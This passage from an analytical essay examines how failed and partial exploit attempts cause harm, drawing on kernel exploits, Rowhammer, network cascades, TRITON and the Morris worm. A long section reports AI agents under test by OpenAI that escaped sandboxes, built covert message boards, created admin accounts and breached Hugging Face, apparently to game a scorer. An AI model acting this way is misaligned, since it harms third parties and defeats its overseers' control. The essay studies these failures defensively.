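Some exploits try again after a quiet failure. The researchers did not want to give these exploits an unfair advantage, so they waited until each run ended in a success or a panic. The table therefore shows how whole runs ended, and a run may have included several tries. The chance that a single try crashes the machine could be much lower than the crash rate in the table.

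The difference between idle and busy systems matters more than the averages. Of the 17 plain exploits, 15 did worse on the busy system. One succeeded in 96% of runs on the idle system but in only 0.3% on the busy one, where it crashed the machine almost every time. People are usually using a busy machine, so crashes were most frequent where they would do the most harm. Someone who tests an exploit on an idle machine will therefore underestimate how often it would crash a server that other people are using.

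Even specialists misjudge these risks. Zeng and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had written kernel exploits, and seven believed that a popular method of making exploits more reliable worked for every type of vulnerability in the study. On an idle system, the method lowered the success rate of 9 of the 17 exploits. In one case the rate fell from 98% to 0.1%, and the exploit nearly always crashed the machine.

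Other researchers report success rates in the same range. *SLUBStick* (Maar, Gast and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier attacks of one type succeeded only about 40% of the time and often crashed the system when they failed. The 40% comes from an older study and covers a single stage of the attack, so complete exploits would have failed more often. *Pspray*, a paper on a different way to make kernel exploits more reliable, reports an average success rate of 56.1% for ten real vulnerabilities before its technique was applied.

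A kernel exploit that fails without a crash can still leave damage in a machine that appears to be working normally. Maar and colleagues point out that attempts leave traces in the kernel, such as corrupted lists, and that triggering the same flaw again can then crash the system.

All three papers also show that this unreliability can be reduced. The combined measures in *K(H)eaps* raised the average success rate to 90.94%. *Pspray* reports 97.92%, and *SLUBStick* reports more than 99% for the most commonly used parts of kernel memory. Crashes become rarer as a result, but this doesn't benefit the machine's owner, because a successful kernel exploit can give an attacker complete control of the machine.

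The percentages are averages over lists of known vulnerabilities, with each counted equally. Real attackers will often choose an exploit that works, so the share of real attacks that end in a crash may be lower. Still, the experiments show that a crash is a common way for this type of exploit to fail.

### Rowhammer

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Accessing one row many times in quick succession makes charge leak from the rows next to it until some of their bits flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, comes from a weak coupling between rows that an attacker can drive far outside its ordinary range. *HammerSim* (2026) cites earlier work in which even harmless programs flipped bits this way by accident under normal workloads.

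An attacker needs to flip particular bits, such as those in the tables that determine which memory a program may use. Most flips are useless for this. *ρHammer* (2025), which presents a Rowhammer attack on recent processors, reports 892 flips on one platform in 38 seconds, of which 61 were exploitable, and 846 on another in 35 seconds, of which 43 were exploitable. About 93% and 95% of the flips were therefore useless to an attacker.

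Some useless flips damage only the attacker's data, because an attacker can look for weak spots in memory that the system has allocated to the attacker's own program. But flips do not always occur where the attacker expects. *OpenGL GPU-Based Rowhammer Attack (Work in Progress)* (2025) describes five runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, each lasting more than 20 hours and producing an average of 1,024 flips. Most were in rows next to the ones under attack, but a few were in unexpected places, and the researchers could only suggest possible causes, such as temperature or the chip's internal rearrangement of rows.

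The effect of a single flip depends heavily on which bit it changes. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first successful Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. The attack produced only eight flips in the four sections of memory tested, yet one flip was enough to reduce the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. The models stored their weights as 16-bit numbers, in a format where changing the least significant bit alters a typical weight by at most about 0.1%, while changing the most significant bit of the exponent can multiply it by 65,536. The attack was designed to do damage and used flips of the second kind. A random flip would usually do much less damage, and often none that anyone would notice.

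A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested four GPU models and found between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte. On the model from the earlier experiment, the rate rose from 16 flips per gigabyte to about 114,000. These tests ran with error correction turned off, so the hardware gave no warning that any data had changed.

Error correction prevents most of this damage. It stores a few extra bits with each small block of data, which allow the GPU to repair one flipped bit in a block and to detect two. Most flips occur alone, so the GPU can repair them. In four sections of memory on one GPU, the researchers found 57,247 flips without error correction. With it turned on, they recorded 95 errors that the hardware could not repair, or very roughly one for every 600 of the earlier flips.

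Of those 95 errors, 94 halted the GPU. This stopped every program on it, including any other users' programs, and the GPU couldn't be used again until someone reset it. The remaining error corrupted data silently. Three bits flipped in one block, and the hardware treated them as a single flip and wrongly changed a fourth bit. Each of the 94 halting errors began with two flipped bits, but failed repairs often changed more, bringing the total to about five on average and as many as 13.

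An attacker trying to take control of the machine could have used 26 of the 94 errors that halted the GPU, as well as the one silent error. The other 68 would have stopped the GPU without helping the attacker. The 26 usable errors also halted it, so a successful attack would often have done the same damage as a failed one.

Lin and colleagues estimate what this would mean for a cloud service. They could cause about one halting error per hour, and an earlier study put the average time to reset a cloud machine at 0.3 hours. The GPU would then be unavailable for

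0.3 / (1.02 + 0.3) ≈ 22.7%

of the time, or about five and a half hours a day, where 1.02 is the average number of hours between errors. This is a calculation rather than an observed outage, and it assumes that an attacker could keep going after every reset without anyone stepping in.

Some effects outlast a reset. After each halting error, the GPU normally replaces the affected row of memory permanently with a spare. Each section of memory has eight spares, and a ninth error in the same section makes the GPU flag itself as defective, which entitles the owner to a replacement. In the tests, this happened within 18 hours.

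Newer memory has offered only temporary protection. According to *TFL* (2026), the first Rowhammer attack on DDR5, the current standard for main memory, worked on just one of ten modules. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 devices tested and gained full control of a computer in as little as 109 seconds. The earlier result therefore reflected the state of the research rather than a property of the chips.

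The GPU attack worked on all four models from one generation, but caused no bit flips on the newer GPUs or the other types of graphics memory that the researchers tried. They could turn on error correction on only one of these four GPUs, because the other three belonged to a cloud provider that did not allow it.

Server GPUs from that generation onwards can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, so an attack that produced such an error should stop only the attacker's own program.

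## How a failed attempt spreads to other systems

A cascade is a failure that causes further failures in connected systems. The PocketOS deletion set off a small cascade in which the company lost its database and its clients then lost track of their bookings. The harm from a failed attempt therefore depends partly on how many other failures it causes, and a small change in the surrounding systems can greatly change that number.

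### When failures die out

The simplest model of a cascade is a branching process. Suppose each failure directly causes R further failures on average, however many have already happened. One initial failure then leads to R failures in the next generation, R² in the one after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

This comes to 2 failures at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a large cascade stops only when nothing is left that can fail or somebody intervenes.

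Cascades vary widely around these averages. If the number of further failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for independent rare events, then at R = 0.9 about 41% of cascades end with the first failure. The average total is still ten failures, with a standard deviation of 30. Someone who sees one failed attempt cause no others has therefore learned little about how many the next might cause.

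Engineers apply this model to blackouts. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) measures how readily a blackout spreads by the average number of outages that each outage directly causes. It puts that number below 1 for cascading blackouts, so the outages always die out eventually. The model is easy to use because it leaves out the physics of the grid, but for the same reason engineers have to validate it before relying on its predictions.

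Cascades can considerably increase the expected harm of an attempt. In the earlier invented example, damaging failures contributed 3 units to an expected harm of 15.5. If those 3 units cover only the first system to fail, and each later failure is equally bad, then R = 0.9 raises the contribution from failures to 30 and the total to 42.5, while successes still contribute 10.

### Overload and dependence

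The branching process treats R as fixed, but one failure can make the next more likely. In many networks, for instance, the working parts have to take over a failed part's load.

Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, modelled this with a network in which every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of energy or information at each step, along the shortest path between them. A node's load is the number of shortest paths that run through it. Its capacity is

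Cⱼ = (1 + α)Lⱼ,

where Lⱼ is the load on node j at the start and α is its spare capacity as a fraction of that load. When a node fails, traffic takes other routes. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails as well, the traffic shifts again, and this continues until no node is overloaded.

Motter and Lai removed single nodes from simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes, in which a few nodes had far more links than the rest. Removing a random node usually had very little effect. When nodes had 20% spare capacity, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even when every node could carry twice its normal load, removing such a node shrank the largest connected part of the network by more than 20%. In a network where every node had three links, neither kind of removal started a cascade, even with 5% spare capacity.

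They also tried the model on a map of the power grid in the western United States, with 4,941 nodes. Removing one heavily loaded node reduced the largest connected part to less than half its size, again even at double capacity. Removing a random node, or one with many links, did not start a large cascade. So an attacker would have needed to know which nodes were heavily loaded.

These results come from a greatly simplified model, which wrongly assumes that electricity follows the shortest path and leaves out operators who could reduce demand or reroute power. They are better evidence that uneven loads make a network vulnerable than a forecast for any particular grid. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applied the same model to the British grid and found that one failed line could overload others far away, so distance from the first failure may offer little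 protection.

Cascades can also spread between networks that depend on each other. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) gives the example of power stations that depend on computers for control and computers that depend on the stations for electricity. In the paper's model, each node in one network depends on one node in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. When some nodes in the first network fail, their partners in the second fail too. This cuts other nodes off from the main body of the second network, so they fail along with their partners in the first. This repeats until the failures stop or no working nodes are left.

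Suppose the links within each network are random, with an average of four per node. A single network keeps a connected main body until it has lost 75% of its nodes, but a pair of interdependent networks collapses once one of them has lost about 39%. (With an average of k links per node, the share of nodes that must survive is 1/k for a single network and 2.4554/k for a pair.) The single network shrinks gradually, whereas the pair drops from about 31% of its nodes working to none at the threshold. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, describes the same contrast between gradual decline in isolated networks and abrupt collapse in interdependent ones.

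Real networks may be sturdier than the model, which allows no backups or repairs and pairs nodes at random, so a major hub may depend on an obscure node in the other network. *The robust-yet-fragile nature of interdependent networks* (Tan and Xia, 2014) cites earlier work in which pairs of networks withstood random failure better the more they resembled each other. A single failed exploit is also very unlikely to disable 39% of a network. It matters more in a system that has already lost many nodes and is close to the threshold, and whose operators may not realize how little margin they have.

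In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow explains why people often cannot stop such a chain once it starts. He calls a system tightly coupled if its steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes. A chemical plant is tightly coupled, while a university is loosely coupled, since one lecturer can fall ill without stopping the other courses. Tightness of coupling is different from strength of interaction. An electrical signal that orders an emergency stop carries very little energy, but the link is extremely tight because the whole plant stops when the signal arrives.

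### Do failed exploits spread further than accidents?

An accidental fault can happen anywhere in a system, but an optimizer that is looking for a way out of its domain will act where that domain meets others. This suggests that its failures may be worse than ordinary faults:

1. An optimizer that wants effects in another domain looks for components that connect the two.
2. These components carry more load than most, or more systems depend on them.
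3. Failures at such components spread further than average.
4. So failed boundary-crossing attempts tend to spread further than random faults.

To test this, researchers could match failed intrusions with accidental faults that did similar initial damage to the same systems, then count the failures that followed each. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The available evidence comes mostly from simulated networks and bears mainly on premise 3.

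Motter and Lai's results support that premise for networks in which loads are very uneven. *Interplay of intra- and inter-dependence affects the robustness of network of networks* (2019) comes closer to the case of a bridge between domains. It examined connected networks of very different sizes, with most links running between the networks rather than within them. The smaller network's nodes became central to the whole system, and removing them broke it apart, though they were a small fraction of all nodes. A few login servers that every department relies on would be in a similar position.

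In other networks, the choice of target matters much less. *Robustness of interdependent networks under targeted attack* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2010) extended Buldyrev's model to failures that favour either well-connected or poorly connected nodes. By their method, two networks with an average of four random links per node collapse when each loses about 22% of its nodes at random. If a node's chance of failing is proportional to its number of links, the figure is a little under 20%. The difference is small because most nodes in networks like these have a similar number of links.

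Huang and colleagues also found that failures of poorly connected nodes can spread. They considered networks with large hubs, again with an average of four links per node, and let the least connected nodes fail first. A single network of this kind would keep a connected core until almost all its nodes had failed, but an interdependent pair collapsed after one network lost about 54% of its nodes, because poorly connected nodes in one network can bring down hubs in the other. Random faults are therefore dangerous in such systems too, which narrows the gap that the argument predicts. Tan and Xia, who combined interdependence with overload, likewise found that deliberate attack made a clear difference to networks with hubs but not to those with more evenly distributed links.

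Premise 2 is the weakest. The simulated attackers choose the busiest nodes, whereas an optimizer chooses whatever gets it across the boundary. Huang and colleagues point out that operators give the Internet's hubs extra protection. A search for neglected flaws may therefore end at a forgotten test server that connects two networks but carries hardly any traffic, and whose crash would affect few other systems. The argument is strongest for components that many systems share and that attackers have good reason to target, such as a kernel.

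### TRITON

In 2017, intruders tampered with the safety system of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) names the plant, but a few months later *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reported that nobody had confidently identified the victim.

A safety instrumented system monitors an industrial process and stops it when conditions become dangerous. Such systems are fail-safe, meaning a fault in them should lead to a harmless state, in this case a shutdown. The refinery used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, and the intruders wrote malware for them known as TRITON.

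The intruders had been in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the controllers. E&E News reports that they got in through a poorly configured firewall. Jeffries and colleagues add that the plant had not properly separated the safety network from the rest, and that its security practices left the controllers open to reprogramming. TRITON was disguised as Schneider's program for reading the controllers' logs. It exploited a previously unknown flaw in the controllers' firmware, the software built into them. The flaw allowed it to change two bytes of memory at a chosen address, and through that change it gained full privileges. It then altered the firmware so that the intruders could read, change and run code on a controller remotely.

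The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022) describes US prosecutors' unproven allegation that Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute, and others designed TRITON to let the refinery run unsafely while everything looked normal. This would have allowed them to damage the plant and injure people nearby. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system carried out two emergency shutdowns. According to Jeffries and colleagues, this happened because a controller's check of its own code failed.

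The first shutdown came in June. The plant blamed a mechanical problem, according to an account circulated by InfoSec News, and the intruders kept their access. The second came at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, when two emergency systems took part of the complex offline. Engineers in the control room had noticed nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant, according to an excerpt from the E&E News story on the Society of Environmental Journalists' page *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*. The refinery went into what one investigator called a "state of panic", and nobody could rule out an insider. Specialists searched the controllers and found the malware only after this second shutdown.

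The failure spread from the controllers to the refinery, which lost production and money while it investigated. Jeffries and colleagues report no physical damage. Security Affairs quotes FireEye, the security firm that analysed the malware, as assessing "with moderate confidence" that the attacker shut the plant down by accident while developing a way to cause physical damage. CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017) quotes FireEye's finding that some controllers entered a "failed safe state", which stopped the process automatically.

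TRITON is a weak example of a dangerous cascade, because the link that carried the failure from the controllers to the plant was a safety mechanism that worked as designed. The shutdown was also far less harmful than what the intruders apparently intended. But it still cost money, and the outcome depended on how the tampering went wrong. If it had disabled the protection without tripping the controllers, the refinery would have kept running without a working safety system, and nobody would have known.

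The case also fits the selection argument. The intruders presumably chose these controllers for their authority over the whole process, which is also why a fault in them stopped it. A failed attack on an office printer would not have stopped the process. However, this comparison doesn't show that failed attacks spread further than accidents at the same place, since an ordinary hardware fault in a controller might well have caused a shutdown too.

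### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that began to spread across the Internet, which then had about 60,000 computers. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal against a criminal conviction, says that he wanted to show how poor network security was. He intended the worm to spread widely while using little computing time and attracting no attention.

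The Morris worm broke into two common types of computer through flaws in a mail program and in a program for looking up users. It also guessed passwords and exploited machines that let each other's users log in without a password. Several copies on one machine would have slowed it down and revealed the worm, so each new copy checked whether another was already running. Morris worried that administrators would block the worm by faking a "yes" to this check, so he made one copy in seven stay regardless of the answer.

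The ruling describes this as the worm copying itself after every seventh "yes". Eugene Spafford, who dealt with the outbreak at Purdue University, describes the code slightly differently in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003). He writes that one copy in seven never looked for others and became "immortal", and that this was probably the main reason machines became overloaded.

Morris had underestimated how often the worm would reach the same machine. One computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell in about seven and a half hours. If all of them had succeeded, the one-in-seven rule would have left about 32 permanent copies. Morris had counted on people restarting their computers, which killed the worm, but they typically did this only every week or two. In Computerwoche's *Where Is Robert Morris Now*, the security researcher Steven Bellovin says that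 Morris got the arithmetic of exponential growth wrong.

The check also had faults. When two copies found each other, the one due to quit did a good part of its password guessing before quitting. On a heavily loaded machine, copies sometimes failed to connect to each other, so surplus copies kept running indefinitely. Each additional copy therefore weakened the check that was supposed to prevent overload, an effect that a branching process with a fixed R would not capture.

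Machines slowed down quickly. *A Tour of the Worm* tracks the average number of jobs waiting to run on the University of Utah's main computer science machine. That average was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of the evening. It reached 5, enough to slow the machine noticeably, about half an hour after infection, and 7 some twenty minutes later. At Princeton, the average reached 68 on the university's main machine, which crashed. Staff at SRI, a research institute in California, shut down more than 120 computers in one of its centres, a third to a half of which turned out to have the worm.

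The overload then hindered the repairs. Morris asked a friend at Harvard for help, and at 3:34 a.m. the friend posted an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping the worm. The network and its machines were so busy that the message took more than 24 hours to get through. At Purdue, Spafford could not read his mail, which included a warning with a partial fix. He suspected a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. Other sites had disconnected themselves to keep the worm out, so they could not receive the instructions for removing it. Most machines were back on the Internet by 8 November. The court estimated that dealing with the worm cost from $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

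Nobody knows how many machines the Morris worm infected. Spafford gives 3,000 to 6,000, or 5% to 10% of the Internet, based on estimates made at the time. Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, gives at least one computer in 20, which matches Spafford's lower percentage. But Graham (2005), in *The Submarine*, claims he was present when somebody invented the figure of 6,000 by guessing that the Internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected a tenth of them. Restarting a machine erased the evidence, so nobody could count the infected machines afterwards. The records from individual sites are much more reliable than any of the totals.

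Most of this harm came from successful break-ins. The worm crossed thousands of boundaries, if the estimates are roughly right, but Morris's plan for it to go unnoticed failed because he chose one rule badly. Many of the failed break-in attempts were harmless. The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 of them over twelve hours, and none of its machines was vulnerable.

Spafford's chronology gives some support to the selection argument. It lists attacks on gateways, the machines that connect a site to the rest of the network, at Berkeley, Princeton, Maryland, Utah and Georgia Tech. A program that searches each computer for connections to others would probably reach gateways early. But staff also watch gateways closely. At Berkeley they discovered the infection because the load looked unusual, so the list may partly reflect where people were looking.

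### Why most failures stay local

There is good reason to expect failed exploits to cause few cascades. In a near-decomposable system such as Simon's building, the weak links that make an exploit unreliable should also weaken any disturbance that passes through them. Experience with accidental faults supports this expectation. Motter and Lai conclude that real networks are quite resistant to random failures, and even blackouts stop spreading.

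This reasoning works well for disturbances that weaken as they travel, such as heat or electrical noise. On many links between computers, however, a message arrives either in full or not at all. If a network lets through only 2% of a worm's attempts, each copy that arrives still works as well as the original.

Whether the worm spreads widely then depends on how many attempts each copy makes. In the branching model, R is the number of attempts per copy multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. With a 2% chance and 40 attempts, R is 0.8, and an outbreak reaches five machines on average, including the first. With 100 attempts, R is 2, and the worm will probably spread until it runs out of vulnerable machines, even though 98% of its attempts fail.

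## Partial crossings and repeated attempts

Every copy of the Morris worm made the same few attempts on each machine it reached, and a copy that failed to get in gained nothing. Many other optimizers can build on an attempt that falls short, because it may still leave them with a password, an account or a useful fact about the target. The success rate of a single attempt is then a poor guide to what a long series of attempts will achieve.

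### Between inside and outside

After a partial crossing, an optimizer has a foothold outside its domain but has not reached its goal. It may have obtained a credential, written a file, created an account or left a process running. Each of these lets a later attempt skip a step. They also tend to go unnoticed, since users who would report a crashed server within minutes have no reason to report an unused account.

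The invented figures used earlier gave a partial crossing 50 units of harm and a success 1,000. That ordering makes sense if the goal is destructive, since a burglar who has only the key to the front door has done less harm than one who has emptied the safe. But if the goal is modest, a partial crossing can lead to more harm than a success. An optimizer that wants a higher test score has no further reason to interfere with anything once it gets one. If it is stuck halfway, it still has a reason to continue and can use what it gained from the partial crossing.

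A partial crossing can also be worse than no crossing, because most safeguards work inside the boundary or at it. A company that tests an agent can record its commands, limit its network connections and switch it off. Once the agent is running commands on somebody else's computer, the company can do much less about what happens there. That computer will have its own safeguards, but its owner chose them for other threats and doesn't know about the agent.

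The agent may also understand its new surroundings poorly. A partial crossing may need only a lucky find, without even the limited knowledge of the target that a fully successful exploit usually requires. The PocketOS agent's wrong guess would have wasted little more than some of a developer's time if its token had reached only the staging system.

Finally, nobody may be looking for a crossing. The agent's operator assumes the agent is still contained, and the owner of the other system doesn't know the agent exists. Each may see an odd log entry or a brief fault and explain it away, as the Saudi refinery did when it blamed the first TRITON shutdown on a mechanical problem.

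None of this makes a partial crossing harmful in itself. If somebody notices a stolen password in time, they can change it in a minute, and the theft has served as a warning. The harm therefore depends largely on how long the crossing goes unnoticed.

### OpenAI's agents, May to July 2026

In the summer of 2026, after a long series of partial crossings, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates here come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the open internet. They got software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran and many agents shared.

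On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not access. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but incidentally wrote a file there. OpenAI does not trace any later event to this file. The report's closing table dates the earliest known file of this kind to 20 April.

On 12 May, another agent was missing a file it needed and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Starting the next day, agents that found such notes added their own, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. The agents didn't need an exploit to do this, because OpenAI had given them a shared login. By 26 May, agents had obtained internet access through Artifactory, partly by using information from the board. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time.

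A month later, on 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory and created their own accounts. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it, so the agents kept their access for eight more days.

Late on 4 July, the volume of agent traffic made Artifactory unavailable. This failure was mildly damaging, and it prompted a response that the less noticeable partial crossings had not. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorized account and changes to the system's configuration, took the installation offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt Artifactory went online early on 6 July, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

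The rebuilt version kept the agents in for less than two days. They reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, and that afternoon they started a new message board that worked differently from the old one. On 9 July they took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running, and used it as a base. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one of its clusters, and downloaded four private code repositories.

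OpenAI did not know that its own agents were involved. Hugging Face detected the intruder itself, through a system that looks for unusual patterns in its security data, and announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calculates that OpenAI learned of its agents' involvement about a week after the breach.

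On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. An alert that day about activity on OpenAI's own systems finally led to an investigation that connected the two companies' problems. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that had carried their messages, and stopped six pods (units of running software).

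The Modal program shows how safeguards stop applying once agents control a computer elsewhere. OpenAI's network rules governed traffic leaving its sandboxes and could not restrict what that computer did. The 27 June alert is a different sort of failure. The agents were still on OpenAI's systems and a tool had flagged their activity, but the people who looked at it thought it was normal for a cybersecurity test. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, which is a reason to treat partial crossings as warnings as well as harms.

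### What the agents were after

Whether the intrusion counts as a success depends on the goal behind it. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI model must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI and Hugging Face describe the intrusion as an attempt to steal the solutions. OpenAI also reports that the agents achieved their objectives. The agents reached five datasets that appear to relate to this test and a similar one.

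In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude instead that the agents attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, and had access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They report that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of finding each other, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained a flag and to fail them for cheating.

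The scorer made no such check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. The agents did not know this, and by 13 July they had still not found a general way to fool the scorer. If this is right, the whole intrusion was a partial crossing. Success would have inflated some test scores at OpenAI, but because the agents kept falling short, they ended up inside another company's systems.

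The transcripts make this account of the motive more convincing than one based only on what the agents took, but it still has limits. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, and the three investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. The mistaken belief was also about the agents' own test rather than the outside world, though it does show that a false belief can keep an optimizer searching long after it could have stopped.

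### How many of the actions led nowhere?

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 of the intruders' actions, according to its replay page, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026). The actions run from the early morning of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, an average of about 163 an hour. Some of the count comes from logs that Hugging Face retrieved from the Modal program, so it includes actions the agents took before they reached Hugging Face.

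The written account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), appears in long extracts in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The extracts include the sentence "Most actions went nowhere" and mention thousands of failed paths that hid the successful one, but they give no count. "Most" implies at least about 8,800 such actions, and the true number could be far higher.

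These figures don't give a success rate, because a single attempt to cross a boundary can take dozens of commands, and a command that lists some files may work and still lead nowhere. They do show that an intruder can fail at most of what it does and still get a long way into a well-defended company. Hugging Face adds that the agents rebuilt their tools and carried on even though each of their short-lived working environments started from scratch. This means that something was surviving outside those environments.

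Some of the agents' stored material remained public. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* presents a security company's catalogue of 544 objects in two public Hugging Face repositories that the agents used for storage. The company retrieved 510 of them, including files taken during the intrusion. In September, an independent group found a much larger collection. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes almost a million web links in which the agents had stored attack material and, in some cases, credentials. The links had been public for more than two months. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used services of this type, but did not know about these links.

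By then the credentials were useless, because Hugging Face had revoked them all in July. Defenders can seldom find every copy of what an intruder took in a partial crossing, but revoking stolen credentials makes every copy of them harmless. Revocation does not help with copied data or with attack material that would work elsewhere.

### The arithmetic of repetition

If each try has the same chance p of success and no try affects another, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula used earlier for the odds of an extreme draw. When p is 1%, that chance is about 10% after ten tries, 50% after 69, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300.

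With the invented figures used earlier, an optimizer that keeps trying can expect 99 failures before its first success, including 15 damaging failures and 5 partial crossings. The chance of at least one damaging failure before the first success is 15/16, or about 94%. For a partial crossing it is 5/6, or about 83%. A response that begins only after an exploit has worked will therefore probably come after a damaging failure.

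The effect of a stronger boundary also depends on how many times the optimizer tries to cross it. The next table extends the earlier case, in which success became ten times rarer, to longer series of attempts.

| Expected harm | Success rate of 1% | Success rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 15.5 | 6.5 |
| Up to 100 tries, stopping at the first success | 983 | 619 |
| As many tries as it takes to succeed once | 1,550 | 6,500 |

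In the first two rows, the stronger boundary reduces the harm. In the last row, it roughly quadruples the harm because the optimizer needs 1,000 tries on average instead of 100 and keeps breaking things at the same rate. The failures account for 5,500 of the 6,500 units of harm.

This calculation treats every failure as equally bad, however many came before it. In practice, a server that is down cannot crash again until somebody restarts it, and its owner would probably intervene before the 150th crash. The last row is therefore an extreme case, but it shows that the number of attempts an optimizer gets is the quantity that matters. A boundary that is very hard to cross but allows unlimited attempts may prevent less harm than an easier one that allows only a few.

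Attempts can also happen in parallel. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym tests that began on 8 July. About 1,200 of them, at most a few per cent, took part in the main message board. Any one agent was unlikely to do so, but with so many running, at least one was likely to, and a single agent was enough to start the board for all the others.

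### When progress is kept

Many exploits need several steps to work one after another. Suppose there are four stages, each with a 10% chance of success, and any failure sends the optimizer back to the beginning. The whole chain works once in 10,000 runs on average. If the optimizer keeps each stage it completes, it needs an average of ten tries per stage, or 40 in all.

These two figures count different things, since a run may include several stages. The chain with resets takes 11,110 single-stage tries, because some runs get past the first stage before they fail. Keeping progress therefore reduces the number of tries by a factor of nearly 280. Simon's safe with clicking dials is easy to open for the same reason.

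Partial crossings make this possible. A stolen credential is a completed stage that stays completed until somebody revokes it. Real systems usually fall somewhere between the two extremes, with some failures costing the optimizer its gains and others not. If s is the share of failures that wipe out all progress, the average number of single-stage tries in this example is

10 × ((1 + 9s)⁴ − 1) / 9s.

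| Share of failures that wipe out all progress | Average number of single-stage tries |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| 10% | 134 |
| 50% | 2,031 |
| 100% | 11,110 |

Even unreliable resets greatly increase the number of attempts the exploit takes. If half of all failures lead to a full reset, the optimizer needs about fifty times as many attempts as it would without resets. Operators who regularly rebuild machines and replace credentials get some of this benefit even if they never detect an intruder.

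A reset has to remove everything that carries progress from earlier attempts, and in the OpenAI case several things did. The rebuild of 6 July dealt with the files and accounts that the agents had left in Artifactory by then. But the problem can recur, as it did on 19 July, when a different model picked up material that other agents had produced. Progress had passed from one optimizer to another, so counting only the second model's tries would have made its route to administrator access look surprisingly short.

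Information also carried over between attempts. When OpenAI's systems reset an agent's container, the agent lost its recent memory and recent work. But according to Wijk and colleagues, the messages it had already posted on the board remained, so it or any other agent could read them and continue.

Training may also have made the model more likely to set up a new message board. OpenAI reports that the agents that did so on 8 July had been through training while the old board existed. Training strengthens behavior that earns a reward, and some agents had been rewarded in training for solving tasks by going outside their intended tools. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the rate of such probing increased as training went on. Deleting files would not undo a habit learned in this way. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because the agents that invented the first board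 in May had no earlier one to learn from, and a capable model might have invented one again. On 25 July, OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the activity, and of models derived from it.

### When one try affects the next

The formula for repeated tries assumes that the tries are independent, but often they are not. In each of the following cases, the first try has a 1% chance of success.

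| What happens after a failure | Chance of success within 100 tries |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes, because the exploit always works on 1% of targets and never on the rest | 1% |
| Nothing changes, because every try is a fresh 1% chance | 63% |
| The chance rises by a tenth of a percentage point | 99.8% |
| The optimizer crosses off one of 100 equally likely options | 100% |

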